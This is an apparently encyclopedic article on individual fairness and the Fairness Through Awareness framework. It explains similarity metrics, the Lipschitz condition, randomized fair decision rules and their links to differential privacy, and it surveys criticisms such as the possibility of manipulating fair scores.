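# Individual Fairness and the Fairness Through Awareness Framework

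## Why fairness was defined by comparing individuals

Individual fairness requires a decision procedure to treat people similarly when they are similar for the purpose of the decision, such as who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview. The requirement comes from computer science. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave it a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They wanted to prevent discrimination against members of particular groups while leaving the decision maker as free as possible to pursue its own goals. They judged two simpler, already familiar approaches insufficient: hiding group membership from the decision maker and equalizing outcomes between groups.

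An August 2010 Wall Street Journal article about online advertising helped prompt this definition of fairness. A tracking network called x+1 collected website visitors' browsing history, location and shopping habits and sorted the visitors into 66 market segments. Capital One then used a visitor's segment to decide which credit card to show. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities toward worse credit offers. This could happen without either company asking about anyone's race.

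Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants and money for 300 loans. One hundred of the applicants belong to a racial minority, which here is the protected group, meaning the group whose members the law or society wants to shield from discrimination. The bank uses a randomized classifier, a decision rule that assigns each applicant a probability for each of two outcomes, loan and no loan. One applicant might have an 80% chance of a loan and another 75%. Banks don't normally make loans at random, but probabilities let the rule treat people slightly differently when they differ slightly, while a yes-or-no rule can only treat two people identically or as differently as possible. A similarity metric assigns each pair of applicants a distance, a number for how different they are as borrowers. Individual fairness requires, roughly, that two applicants' chances of a loan never differ by more than the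 distance between them.

The idea that similar people should be treated similarly is much older than its mathematical formulation. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that quarrels over distribution arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) gives the usual short form, "treat like cases as like", and describes the principle as generally accepted. The hard part is deciding which similarities matter. In the *Politics*, Aristotle asks "equality or inequality of what?" and gives the example of equally skilled flute players. The better born among them have no claim to better flutes, because birth does nothing for their playing. So a difference matters when it bears on the task. People still disagree about which differences those are, which is why some critics call the principle empty. The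 principle is also compatible with gross injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) points out that it gave little support to critics of social hierarchy, since anyone who believed that slaves or the poor were naturally inferior could class them as unlike cases. Dwork and colleagues inherit both the principle and this gap, because their definition requires someone to supply a metric of how similar two individuals are.

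### Ignoring the protected attribute

The obvious way to stop a bank from discriminating by race is to keep race out of its data. Dwork and colleagues call this "fairness through blindness", and other writers call it fairness through unawareness. Lenders take it seriously. US antidiscrimination law recognizes a harm called disparate treatment, the use of a protected attribute or a stand-in for it to make decisions, and Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes building models without protected attributes as the typical way to minimize it. (Sharma works at Upstart, a lending company.)

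Blindness to group membership fails because the remaining data usually reveal it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loan records containing nothing about skin colour. The system learns that people from one postal code often defaulted and uses the postal code to predict default. If most people in that district belong to a minority, the bank turns away members of that minority even though it never recorded who belongs to it. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call data that reveal group membership in this way "redundant encodings".

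Sharma uses Bayes' rule to measure how much one field reveals about group membership. The odds that someone belongs to the group, given a feature, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more common the feature is among members than among others. In the bank's pool, the odds of membership start at 1 to 9. If minority applicants are 36 times as likely as the rest to live in a certain district, the odds for an applicant from that district are 36 to 9, so four in five of them belong to the minority. An average over all applicants can hide how much a field reveals about some of them. Sharma gives the example of a yes-or-no field that is "no" for every non-member and "yes" for only some members. The field may reveal very little about membership on average, but everyone with a "yes" is certainly a member, and a flexible model can identify those people.

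Several fields together can also reveal a personal trait. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) note in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that a name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself, while a browsing history can reveal it through many small clues. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2009 study of Facebook friendships, nicknamed "Gaydar", which found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends predicted whether he was interested in men. Deleting his own answer to that question would have hidden little. Data that encodes a trait indirectly can do harm even if no one knows it does so.

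A bank could respond by deleting the stand-ins as well. But the postal code may also help predict repayment, and Barocas and Selbst argue that criteria relevant to a decision are often also reliable markers of group membership. If the bank deletes them all, its predictions get worse for everybody. Sharma proposes adjusting such features instead, so that no single one reveals group membership but each keeps some of its predictive value. This seems sensible, but finding the features and training the adjustment both require data, or at least estimates, on applicants' race.

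### Equal rates between groups

The other approach ignores how the bank reaches its decisions and checks the results. Statistical parity requires that two groups receive each outcome at the same rate. Write S for the minority and T for the other applicants. For a loan, parity up to a tolerance ε means

|Pr(loan | applicant in S) − Pr(loan | applicant in T)| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0 and 300 loans to give, the bank lends to 30 of the 100 minority applicants and 270 of the other 900. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes one looser version, which compares the ratio of the two rates with a threshold, often four-fifths to match a rule of thumb in US law. With that threshold, if the majority's rate is 30%, the minority's must be about 24% or more.

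Parity has an advantage over blindness. Under exact parity, one borrower in ten belongs to the minority, the same share as among applicants, so learning that someone got a loan gives no clue to that person's group. The bank can't satisfy parity by replacing race with a postal code, because parity is checked on approval rates, whichever data fields produced them. Dwork and colleagues accept this but object that rates are averages, and they describe three situations in which the averages match while individuals are treated badly.

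"Fairness Through Awareness" calls one failure of statistical parity reduced utility. Suppose the minority's culture steers its most talented students toward science and engineering and its less talented students toward finance, while the majority's culture does the reverse. A bank that doesn't know this looks for talent among applicants with finance degrees. If the majority is nine times as large as the minority, and 270 majority applicants and 30 minority applicants have finance degrees, lending to exactly those 300 people gives perfect parity. But the bank has picked the weaker minority applicants and passed over the engineers, so it loses good borrowers and the engineers lose loans. The bank may never notice, because the rule works for the majority and so still looks accurate overall. A blind rule makes the same mistake because it ignores group membership.

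In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a more harmful case, the bank lends at equal rates to both groups, but it chooses the 270 majority applicants most likely to repay and the 30 minority applicants least likely to. A few years later, the bank has a record of minority borrowers defaulting in large numbers, which it can use as "evidence" for refusing them. A lender would have to forgo profit to do this on purpose, and Dwork and colleagues call it senseless. But a bank can build the same bad record more slowly, without malice, by selecting carefully among majority applicants and filling its minority quota at random. They report that something similar apparently happens in hiring, where auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates but nobody checks whether the firms invite the strongest ones. Carey and Wu list the same weakness, which they call laziness, among the drawbacks of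 parity.

Subset targeting is possible because parity for a group does not imply parity for parts of the group. If half of the minority applicants are women, the bank can give all 30 minority loans to men without violating parity. Dwork and colleagues also give a medical example. Suppose the protected group is HIV-positive people, a tenth of whom have AIDS. A rule could place everyone with AIDS in one category together with a random tenth of HIV-negative people. Parity holds because HIV-positive and HIV-negative people are placed in that category at the same rate. An advertiser that refuses to deal with anyone in the category excludes every person with AIDS, while losing a tenth of its HIV-negative customers.

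The examples show that a bank can satisfy parity and still wrong people. The self-fulfilling prophecy is probably the most telling example, because ordinary carelessness is enough to cause it. Equal rates can still be desirable, and Dwork and colleagues keep parity as a separate goal for cases that call for affirmative action. But in each example, the wronged person would complain by comparing themselves with someone else. The minority engineer, for instance, would say that they are as good a risk as the majority financier who got the loan. Neither blindness nor parity involves such a comparison between individuals.

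### The practices the framework was meant to stop

Dwork and colleagues attach to their paper a "catalog of evils", an informal list of conduct that a definition of fairness ought to rule out. Besides the self-fulfilling prophecy, it contains:

- Explicit discrimination, where the bank checks for membership in the group and gives members a worse outcome.
- Discrimination through redundant encodings, where the bank replaces that check with one that is equivalent in practice.
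- Redlining, the arbitrary denial or limiting of financial services in particular neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are people of colour or poor.
- Cutting off a segment of the population in which the group is over-represented. Members needn't be a majority there. If the minority is 10% of the population and 20% of some district, abandoning the district hits the minority disproportionately.
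- Reverse tokenism. A rejected minority applicant accuses the bank of discrimination, and the bank answers by pointing to an obviously better qualified majority applicant whom it also rejected. By sacrificing one excellent customer the bank acquires a reply to every complaint.

Blindness prevents explicit discrimination but none of the other practices described here. Parity does somewhat better, because refusing to lend in a heavily minority district lowers the minority's loan rate, but the bank can offset this by lending to other members of the group elsewhere. Parity is useless against reverse tokenism, because one rejection among 900 people barely changes the rate. Limiting how differently the bank may treat each pair of similar applicants does restrict reverse tokenism, because the rejected applicant resembles other strong applicants who got loans. This assumes a metric that places the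 right people close together. Dwork and colleagues left open whether a suitable metric would do better than parity at hiding sensitive facts, as in the AIDS example.

### What "awareness" refers to

The "awareness" in the paper's title comes from the metric. Dwork later described it more concretely as "cross-cultural awareness" in a 2016 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*. The interview again uses the example of the students, in which a minority student who studies mathematics should count as similar to a majority student who studies finance. The abstract for a talk by Dwork, also titled *Fairness Through Awareness*, makes the general claim that treating similar people similarly "requires understanding of sub cultures of the population".

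For the bank, this means that the minority engineer and the majority financier should be close together, while two financiers from different groups may be far apart. A comparison that ignores group membership would put the first pair far apart and the second close together. To avoid this, whoever builds the metric has to know each applicant's group and what a finance degree indicates in that group. This is why an interviewee told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in The Living Library's *Algorithms and Bias*, that being fair sometimes requires using sensitive information, although the instinct may be to hide it.

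The bank doesn't necessarily need to hold that information. In Dwork and colleagues' framework, a trusted data owner holds the personal data and classifies people on behalf of a vendor, which is not trusted. In the credit card case, Capital One was the vendor and the tracking network was the data owner. Dwork and colleagues add that an outside party could use a metric to check a decision rule for unfairness, even if the metric uses data that the rule never had.

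### What a metric is

A metric is a rule for measuring distance, in this case the distance d(x, y) between applicants x and y. The distance is never negative, it is 0 between an applicant and himself or herself, and it is symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). For example, if Ana is 0.1 from Ben and Ben is 0.2 from Carla, then Ana is at most 0.3 from Carla.

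Dwork and colleagues require only that the metric d be symmetric and non-negative, with d(x, x) = 0. They add the triangle inequality when they prove results about groups. Leaving it out of the definition changes little. If Ana's chance of a loan is within 0.1 of Ben's, and Ben's is within 0.2 of Carla's, then Ana's is within 0.3 of Carla's, whatever distance the metric assigns to Ana and Carla.

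The framework allows two different people to be at distance 0, whereas the textbook definition of a metric requires different points to be some distance apart. The bank must give two people at distance 0 exactly the same chance of a loan. By the triangle inequality, they are also the same distance from everyone else, so they are interchangeable for this decision. The minority engineer and the majority financier could be such a pair. They may differ in race, training, age and address, and a metric for some other decision might put them far apart, but if none of those differences bears on lending, their distance as borrowers is 0.

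## The Lipschitz condition and the best rule that satisfies it

To compare the distance between two applicants with how differently a bank treats them, Dwork and colleagues need a second number, for the difference in treatment. A decision rule M is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

The people x and y belong to V, the set of people whom the rule classifies. A is the set of possible outcomes, such as loan and no loan, and M(x) lists the probability of each outcome for x, for instance 0.8 for a loan and 0.2 for no loan. The similarity metric d gives the distance between x and y, and the treatment distance D gives the distance between their lists of probabilities. The inequality is called a Lipschitz condition because it limits how fast the output of M can change as its input changes.

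Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example of a violation. Two college applicants have similar grades and test scores and went to the same high school, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The metric ignores family wealth and puts them about 0.01 apart. An algorithm, perhaps because it learned from past admissions, gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The treatment distance is 0.2, twenty times what the condition allows. To comply, the college must bring the two chances within one percentage point of each other, at any level.

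The condition only limits how differently the bank may treat two people. The bank may treat two very different people alike, and a rule that gives everyone the same chance always passes. The limit also depends on the scale of the metric. If a regulator doubled every distance, the ranking of who resembles whom would stay the same, but the limit on differences in treatment would double.

### Two ways to measure the difference in treatment

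The usual treatment distance is the total variation distance. For two lists of probabilities P and Q,

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum runs over all outcomes a. Suppose a card company shows one visitor a good card, an ordinary card or no card with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another visitor with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.1. Without the halving, the sum would count the same shift of probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. For a yes-or-no outcome, D_tv is simply the difference between the two people's chances of a yes.

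Dwork and colleagues also use the relative ℓ∞ distance, which compares ratios:

D_∞(P, Q) = max over a of ln max{P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a)}.

With this distance, the condition means that no outcome may be more than e^d(x, y) times as likely for one person as for the other. For Fleisher's applicants, the chances of admission have a ratio of about 1.3, but the chances of rejection are 0.1 and 0.3, a ratio of 3. The distance is the natural logarithm of the larger ratio, so D_∞ = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

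Total variation never exceeds 1, so it suits a metric that places very similar people close to 0 apart and very dissimilar people close to 1 apart. Each distance can then be read as a difference in probability. The relative distance has no upper limit, so it suits a metric that places similar people much less than 1 apart and dissimilar people much more than 1 apart. With such a metric, the Lipschitz condition barely constrains how the bank treats dissimilar people.

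The relative distance is also more sensitive to rare outcomes. If a bank's fraud filter freezes x's account with probability 0.001 and y's with probability 0.01, the total variation distance is only 0.009, but the relative distance is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If an outcome is impossible for x but possible for y, the relative distance is infinite, so a rule that satisfies the relative condition can't approve x with probability 1 and y with probability 0.99. Since D_tv ≤ 1 − e^(−D_∞) ≤ D_∞, any rule that satisfies the relative condition also satisfies the total variation condition for the same metric.

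### Finding the cheapest fair rule

Many rules satisfy the condition for a given metric. To choose among them, Dwork and colleagues use a loss function L(x, a), the cost to the decision maker of giving outcome a to person x. The best fair rule solves this problem:

minimize Σ M(x)(a) · L(x, a), summed over all people x and outcomes a,

subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y,

where M(x)(a) is the probability that x gets outcome a. Each person's probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. (Dwork and colleagues minimize the average loss per person, which leads to the same rule.)

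The unknowns are the probabilities, and the total loss is a weighted sum of them. For both treatment distances, the fairness condition reduces to inequalities between weighted sums. The problem is therefore a linear program, and a computer can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the number of people and outcomes.

Suppose a bank has three applicants, with d(x, y) = 0.1, d(y, z) = 0.3 and d(x, z) = 0.4. It expects x and y to repay, and refusing either costs it 1 in lost profit. It expects z to default, and approving z costs 1.5. Write p_x, p_y and p_z for the chances of approval. With total variation as the treatment distance, the bank minimizes

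(1 − p_x) + (1 − p_y) + 1.5 p_z

while keeping each pair of chances within the pair's distance.

| Rule | p_x | p_y | p_z | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best fair rule | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the bank is certain to approve x and y, it can't lower z's chance of approval below 0.7, because z is only 0.3 from y. At 0.7, the loss is 1.05. Lowering y's chance to 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, but it lets the bank lower z's to 0.6, which reduces the loss by 0.15. So y's chance of approval falls by 0.1 because y is similar to z, even though the bank wants y as a customer.

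No fair rule does better. The condition requires p_z ≥ p_y − 0.3 and p_z ≥ p_x − 0.4. Adding half of the second inequality to the first gives 1.5 p_z ≥ p_y + 0.5 p_x − 0.5. Substituting this into the total loss gives a loss of at least 1.5 − 0.5 p_x, which is never below 1.

The choice of treatment distance matters a lot. If the bank used the relative distance with the same three numbers, its best rule would approve x, y and z with chances of about 0.615, 0.574 and 0.426, at a loss of about 1.45, which is hardly better than approving everyone. Distances of 0.1 to 0.4 are loose enough to be useful as limits on differences in probability but tight as limits on ratios.

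The linear program also lets a data owner work for a vendor it doesn't trust. The data owner solves the program and draws the outcomes, while the vendor can express its preferences through the loss function, which Dwork and colleagues allow either party, or both together, to define. The vendor can therefore profit from its market research, but no loss function can override the fairness condition. Suppose the vendor dislikes z and assigns a loss of 100 to approving z. The best fair rule then always refuses z, but it can approve x with probability at most 0.4 and y with probability at most 0.3. The vendor can exclude z only by also refusing x and y most of the time, even though it wants their business.

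A bank may know only a sample of its future applicants, and Dwork and colleagues mention that extending a rule from a sample to everyone is difficult. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, solve this for a decision maker that learns from the results of its own decisions. They run the linear program on the people seen so far and extend the solution with a formula that McShane published in 1934. Suppose a newcomer w is 0.2 from x, 0.15 from y and 0.25 from z. Their chances limit w's chance to at most 1.2, 1.05 and 0.85 respectively, so the upper limit is 0.85. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 0.8. If the bank always uses the upper limit, capped at 1, the triangle inequality guarantees that the extended rule also satisfies the condition between any two newcomers.

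### Why the rule needs chance

Under a yes-or-no rule, the total variation distance between two applicants is either 0 or 1, so any two people less than 1 apart must get the same answer. In the example, the bank would have to approve all three applicants or refuse all three, and its lowest possible loss would rise from 1.0 to 1.5. If a bank with more applicants can line them up from best to worst so that each is 0.1 from the next, it must give all of them the same answer, however far apart the first and last are. A randomized rule can lower the probability of approval by 0.1 at each step, so it can go from certain approval to certain refusal in ten steps.

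Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study applicants who can change their features to get a better decision. They show that a fixed cutoff score violates the Lipschitz condition under mild assumptions, so they instead draw the cutoff at random. Two applicants' chances then differ only by the probability that the cutoff falls between their scores. For applicants with close scores, this probability is small if no narrow range of cutoffs is too likely. They divide the possible cutoffs into intervals and use a linear program to find the most accurate distribution that respects this limit.

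The best fair rule may randomize for only some applicants. Xue and colleagues write the condition as |p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ c‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary distance between two applicants' features and a smaller c makes the condition stricter. They assume that the decision maker's gain from approving someone is a linear function of the features, so the applicants whose approval would bring neither gain nor loss form a flat boundary. The best fair rule randomizes only within a distance 1/c of this boundary and elsewhere makes the same decisions as an unconstrained rule.

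This limits the loss from imposing fairness. The band around the boundary is about 1/c wide, and a wrong decision about anyone in it adds a loss at most proportional to 1/c. Xue and colleagues prove that, once c is large enough, the average loss from imposing fairness is proportional to 1/c². Halving c makes the condition twice as strict and roughly quadruples this loss. The result assumes that applicants are spread over the whole range of features, so it wouldn't apply directly to three people like x, y and z.

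A bank with a fixed number of loans needs one more linear constraint, that the chances add up to that number. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) describe the solution when the metric depends only on a merit score u, with d(x, y) = c|u(x) − u(y)|. The rule multiplies every score by c, adds the same constant to each, and cuts the results off at 0 and 1, with the constant chosen so that the chances add up to the number of places. Their example has four candidates and two places. The rule multiplies each score by 2 and subtracts 0.6, which gives chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. They credit Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) with the proof that this "clipped linear" lottery is the best fair rule. It is easy to explain to applicants, and it accepts or rejects the clearest cases on merit, without a draw.

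Randomized decisions also have drawbacks. Individual fairness limits differences in probability before the draw, so two applicants with the same 50% chance may still get different answers. Wu, Chen and Liu point out in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) that even the same person may get different answers on different occasions. That seems unfair, and someone who can apply repeatedly will eventually be accepted.

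The way the bank makes the random draw also affects how often similar applicants get different answers. If it draws separately for each applicant, y and z in the example get different answers 42% of the time, although the distance between them is only 0.3. Wu and colleagues analyze an alternative in which the bank draws one number r between 0 and 1 for everyone and approves each applicant whose chance is at least r. Then y and z get different answers only when r falls between 0.6 and 0.9, which happens 30% of the time. With this shared draw, the probability that any two applicants get different answers equals the difference between their chances, which the Lipschitz condition limits to at most the distance between them.

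A shared draw makes the total less predictable. With separate draws, lucky and unlucky applicants tend to cancel out in a large pool, but one high r hurts everyone at once. Wu and colleagues therefore also propose a compromise that usually gives similar applicants the same threshold and dissimilar applicants different ones, which keeps the totals steadier and loosens the fairness guarantee only slightly. They also prove that some slack is unavoidable if a bank draws from a finite list of yes-or-no rules and applicants can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Unless every rule ignores the applicant, at least one has a point where its answer flips. Two people on either side of that point get different answers whenever that rule is drawn, so their chance of being treated differently is at least the chance of drawing it. If a computer picks r from a million possible values, the guarantee therefore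 holds only up to a tiny error.

### Processing the outcome later

In the credit card example, suppose the tracking network's assignment of visitors to market segments satisfies the condition. Dwork and colleagues show that Capital One's choice of card then satisfies it too, as long as the choice procedure depends only on the segment. The procedure can be random.

To see why, suppose Capital One shows its gold card to visitors in segments 3, 8 and 20, so a visitor's chance of seeing it is the chance of landing in one of those segments. The total variation distance between two visitors is the largest difference between their chances of landing in the same set of segments, so their chances of seeing the gold card differ by at most that distance. For the relative distance, if each segment is at most e^d times as likely for one visitor as for the other, the same holds for any set of segments.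 A random procedure is an average of procedures that fix the card for each segment, and averaging can't increase the difference.

So the data owner doesn't have to inspect what the vendor does next. But the guarantee would fail if Capital One looked up a visitor's address or purchase history and combined it with the segment. Its choice would then depend on more than the outcome of the fair rule, and two visitors in the same segment could see different cards because of where they live or what they've bought.

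### Differential privacy as a special case

Differential privacy is a standard for algorithms that answer questions about databases of personal records. A researcher might ask how many patients in a hospital database smoke. The algorithm adds randomness to its answer so that it is hard to tell from the answer whether a particular patient's record is in the database. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

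Differential privacy has the same form as individual fairness with the relative distance. Let x and y be databases instead of people, let the outcomes be the possible answers, and let d(x, y) be ε times the number of records by which x and y differ. Then D_∞(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) is the definition of ε-differential privacy. If two databases differ by three records, the probability of any answer can differ by a factor of at most e^(3ε), which also follows from changing one record at a time. Dwork and colleagues therefore say their definition generalizes differential privacy. The loss function also carries over, since a researcher wants an answer close to the truth, much as a vendor wants an accurate description of a customer.

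Privacy researchers generalized the definition in the same way. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) replaces the number of differing rows with any metric that fits the application. *Metric geometry of the privacy-utility tradeoff* (Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2024) calls the resulting requirement metric privacy. Apart from a scaling factor, metric privacy is the relative version of individual fairness.

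A differentially private algorithm isn't necessarily fair, even though differential privacy and individual fairness share a formula. Differential privacy compares what an algorithm does with two versions of a database, while individual fairness compares what it does to two people. Ordinary differential privacy also doesn't account for how much a record changes. Goldberg and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that chooses randomly between two sets of candidates, favouring one set if a single review score is above one half and the other if it isn't. The bias is small enough for the rule to be differentially private, but raising the score from just below one half to just above it changes every candidate's chance of being chosen. Metric privacy rules this out because it requires a tiny change in the score to have a tiny effect.

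### A rule that needs no optimization

For 1,000 applicants, the linear program has constraints for 499,500 pairs of people, and it gives no general estimate of its solution's loss. Dwork and colleagues therefore also adapt the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced for differential privacy in 2007. The possible outcomes are the people. Giving x the outcome y means treating x as if x were y, for example by offering the loan terms that suit y. The loss is d(x, y), so it is small when x is treated like someone similar. Treating everyone as themselves would have no loss, but it would violate the Lipschitz condition because any two people would get entirely different outcomes.

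The mechanism blurs people together instead. It gives x the outcome y with probability

e^(−d(x, y)/2) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of e^(−d(x, v)/2) over all people v, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three applicants above, it treats x as x with probability 0.36, as y with 0.34 and as z with 0.30. It barely distinguishes them, because on the relative scale they are all close together. It becomes more discriminating when many people are much more than 1 apart.

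By the triangle inequality, replacing x with another person x′ changes the distance to any y by at most d(x, x′), so the numerator changes by a factor of at most e^(d(x, x′)/2). Every term of Z, and therefore Z itself, changes by at most the same factor. The two factors multiply to e^d(x, x′), which is what the relative condition allows. Dwork and colleagues omit the division by 2 from their printed formula, so the mechanism satisfies the condition only with all distances doubled. This matches the factor of 2 in the guarantee in *Privacy-Compatibility For General Utility Metrics* (2010). Boedihardjo and colleagues include the division. This correction changes the constants in the loss bounds but not their general form.

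### How much loss the condition forces

The loss depends on the doubling dimension of the space of people, a measure of how crowded the space is. A ball of radius R around a person x contains everyone within distance R of x. The doubling dimension is the smallest number k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball. On a line, two half-length intervals cover any interval, so k = 1. In a plane, covering a disc takes seven discs of half the radius, just under 2³, so k is about 3. Each additional independent way people can differ raises k.

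Dwork and colleagues prove that if k is fixed and no two people are arbitrarily close together, the average loss of the exponential mechanism stays below a constant, however many people there are. The number of people within distance r of x grows, on average, no faster than a power of r that depends on k, while the probability of treating x as any particular person at distance r shrinks exponentially as r increases. Distant people therefore contribute little to the average loss, even though there are many of them. This argument fails for databases because their doubling dimension is large.

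The constant in this bound grows at least exponentially with k, so the bound is weak for people who differ in many independent ways. Some growth is unavoidable, because Dwork and colleagues construct spaces with doubling dimension proportional to k in which every rule that satisfies the relative condition has an average loss of at least a constant times k. They scatter a large number of people at random over a sphere of radius 100k. If a rule that satisfies this condition had an average loss of at most k/100, then for at least half of the people it would usually pick an outcome very close to the person.

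For some person x, at least 4^k/10 of these well-served people lie within distance k of x and more than k/2 from one another. The rule gives each of them an outcome in their own small neighbourhood with probability at least 1/2. Since they are within distance k of x, the condition requires the rule to give x an outcome in each of those neighbourhoods with probability at least e^(−k)/2. The neighbourhoods don't overlap, so these probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But their sum is at least (4/e)^k/20, which is more than 1 from k = 8 onward. There are too many distinct people near x for a fair rule to serve each of them accurately.

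That left a wide gap between a lower bound proportional to k and an upper bound that grows at least exponentially, and Dwork and colleagues asked whether the upper bound could be improved. Boedihardjo and colleagues prove a much better one by restricting the exponential mechanism's outcomes to a set of people who are all at least some minimum distance apart. For a ball in ordinary space, they show that the best achievable loss for the worst-served person is proportional to the dimension or the radius of the ball, whichever is smaller. When the radius is smaller, giving everyone the same outcome works about as well as any other rule.

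Their argument for the mechanism also works for doubling dimension in general. It requires at most e^(r/3) selected people within distance r of anyone. If the selected people are more than 5k apart, the definition of doubling dimension allows at most max(1, (4r/5k)^k) of them within distance r, which never exceeds e^(r/3). The loss is then at most a constant times k, which matches the lower bound and answers the question.

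The exponential mechanism is still a poor choice for a bank that has to fill a fixed number of places by merit. Goldberg and colleagues compare a version of it with the clipped linear lottery when both are equally sensitive to changes in the scores. Their bound on the exponential mechanism's worst-case loss is larger than the bound for the lottery by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The mechanism also gives even the weakest candidate some chance of a place, while the lottery can give very weak candidates none.

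## What the condition does not protect against

Even with a correct similarity metric that everyone agrees on, a decision rule can satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people and still treat people badly. The condition limits how far apart two people's chances of a given outcome may be, but not how high those chances are or which person does better. It also applies to one rule at a time, while most people face several.

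### Treating everyone alike and badly

Fleisher describes a college whose admissions system recommends rejecting every applicant. This satisfies the condition, as does any rule that gives everyone the same chance, but applicants who would have done well at the college can rightly call it unfair. In another of Fleisher's cases, developers build a system that gives similar defendants similar scores for their risk of reoffending, then raise every score by the same large amount. Two defendants' scores might rise from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.7. The difference is still 0.1, but both defendants look far more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

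Anyone can produce more such cases by arbitrarily changing a fair rule so that it worsens everyone's outcome equally. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at best a necessary condition for fairness, so it can't define fairness. Some critics doubt that it is even necessary. Johnson and Jordan, whom Fleisher cites, object that treating like cases alike would forbid useful sharp limits such as a minimum driving age, because someone a day too young to drive is almost identical to someone who has just reached the minimum age.

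This seems decisive against individual fairness as a definition. It is less damaging to the whole framework in "Fairness Through Awareness", which also looks for the fair rule with the lowest loss. In the example with three loan applicants, refusing everyone cost the bank twice as much as the best fair rule. But minimizing loss protects people only if the decision maker loses something by treating them badly. If a court is blamed for crimes by people it releases but faces no consequences for detaining people needlessly, inflated risk scores may suit it.

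### Manipulating a fair score

Fleisher's cases hurt everybody. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, looks for ways to hurt a particular group while keeping the condition intact. Suppose a fair rule gives each loan applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the treatment distance is the difference between two scores. A manipulator then replaces every score s with a new score φ(s). The condition still holds if φ never moves two scores further apart, because then

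|φ(M(x)) − φ(M(y))| ≤ |M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Several kinds of function have this property:

- A shift adds the same number to every score or subtracts it, as in the case of the defendants. Suppose a bank considers only applicants who score at least 50. Most minority applicants score between 50 and 59, and most others score above 60. Subtracting 10 from every score excludes most of the minority. A manipulator can also lift a favoured group that scores just below the cutoff.
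- A reflection turns the scale around. If the manipulator reflects it at 50, a score of 80 becomes 20 and a score of 20 becomes 80. Every difference stays the same size, but the best applicants are now the worst.
- A local contraction gives everyone in some interval the same score. To turn all scores between 60 and 80 into 70, the manipulator must also lower the scores above 80 by 10 and raise those below 60 by 10. If a group's members mostly score between 60 and 80, its best members no longer stand out from its weakest.

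Contracting the whole scale to one point produces a constant rule, which treats everyone the same, such as refusing every applicant. Räz adds that a constant rule can be unfair even if nobody intends harm. For example, a flat income tax takes the same percentage from rich and poor, but losing that percentage matters more to the poor.

The folding map reverses the order of scores in an interval from a to b, leaves lower scores unchanged, and subtracts 2(b − a) from higher ones. For the interval from 50 to 70, a score s inside the interval becomes 100 − s, and a score above 70 falls by 40.

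| Original score | Score after folding |
|---|---|
| 45 | 45 |
| 55 | 45 |
| 65 | 35 |
| 80 | 40 |

The applicant with 65 now ranks below the one with 45, and the applicant with 80 ranks below the one with 55. The condition still holds because the change works like folding a paper scale at 50 and 70. Folding can bring two marks closer together, but it can't move them further apart.

If the score is an applicant's percentage chance of a loan, the folded rule satisfies the same total variation condition as the original one. Räz points out that this closely resembles the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a bank lends to the weaker members of a minority and later cites their defaults. "Fairness Through Awareness" uses that example against statistical parity, but its own condition also permits it.

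### What a manipulator needs and what could stop one

All these functions depend only on the score, so they treat people with the same score alike, whatever their group. A manipulator can therefore hurt one group in particular only if the groups' scores differ. Suppose the minority applicants' chances of a loan are spread evenly between 50% and 70%, while the other applicants' chances are all below 50% and average 40%. Folding the interval from 50% to 70% lowers the minority's average chance from 60% to 40%, with the largest losses for its strongest applicants, and leaves the other applicants' chances unchanged.

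A manipulator must also care more about harming the targeted group than about sparing everyone else. If the other applicants all scored above 70, each of them would lose 40 points, as many as the worst-hit member of the minority. Räz therefore thinks that individual fairness protects people well when groups are evenly mixed and the manipulator wants to spare one of them, but poorly when groups are unevenly spread or the manipulator doesn't care who else suffers. He adds that a sufficiently hostile manipulator might fold an interval in which both groups are equally common. This would be cruel, but it probably wouldn't be discrimination under Räz's definition, which requires a group to end up at a relative disadvantage because of who its members are.

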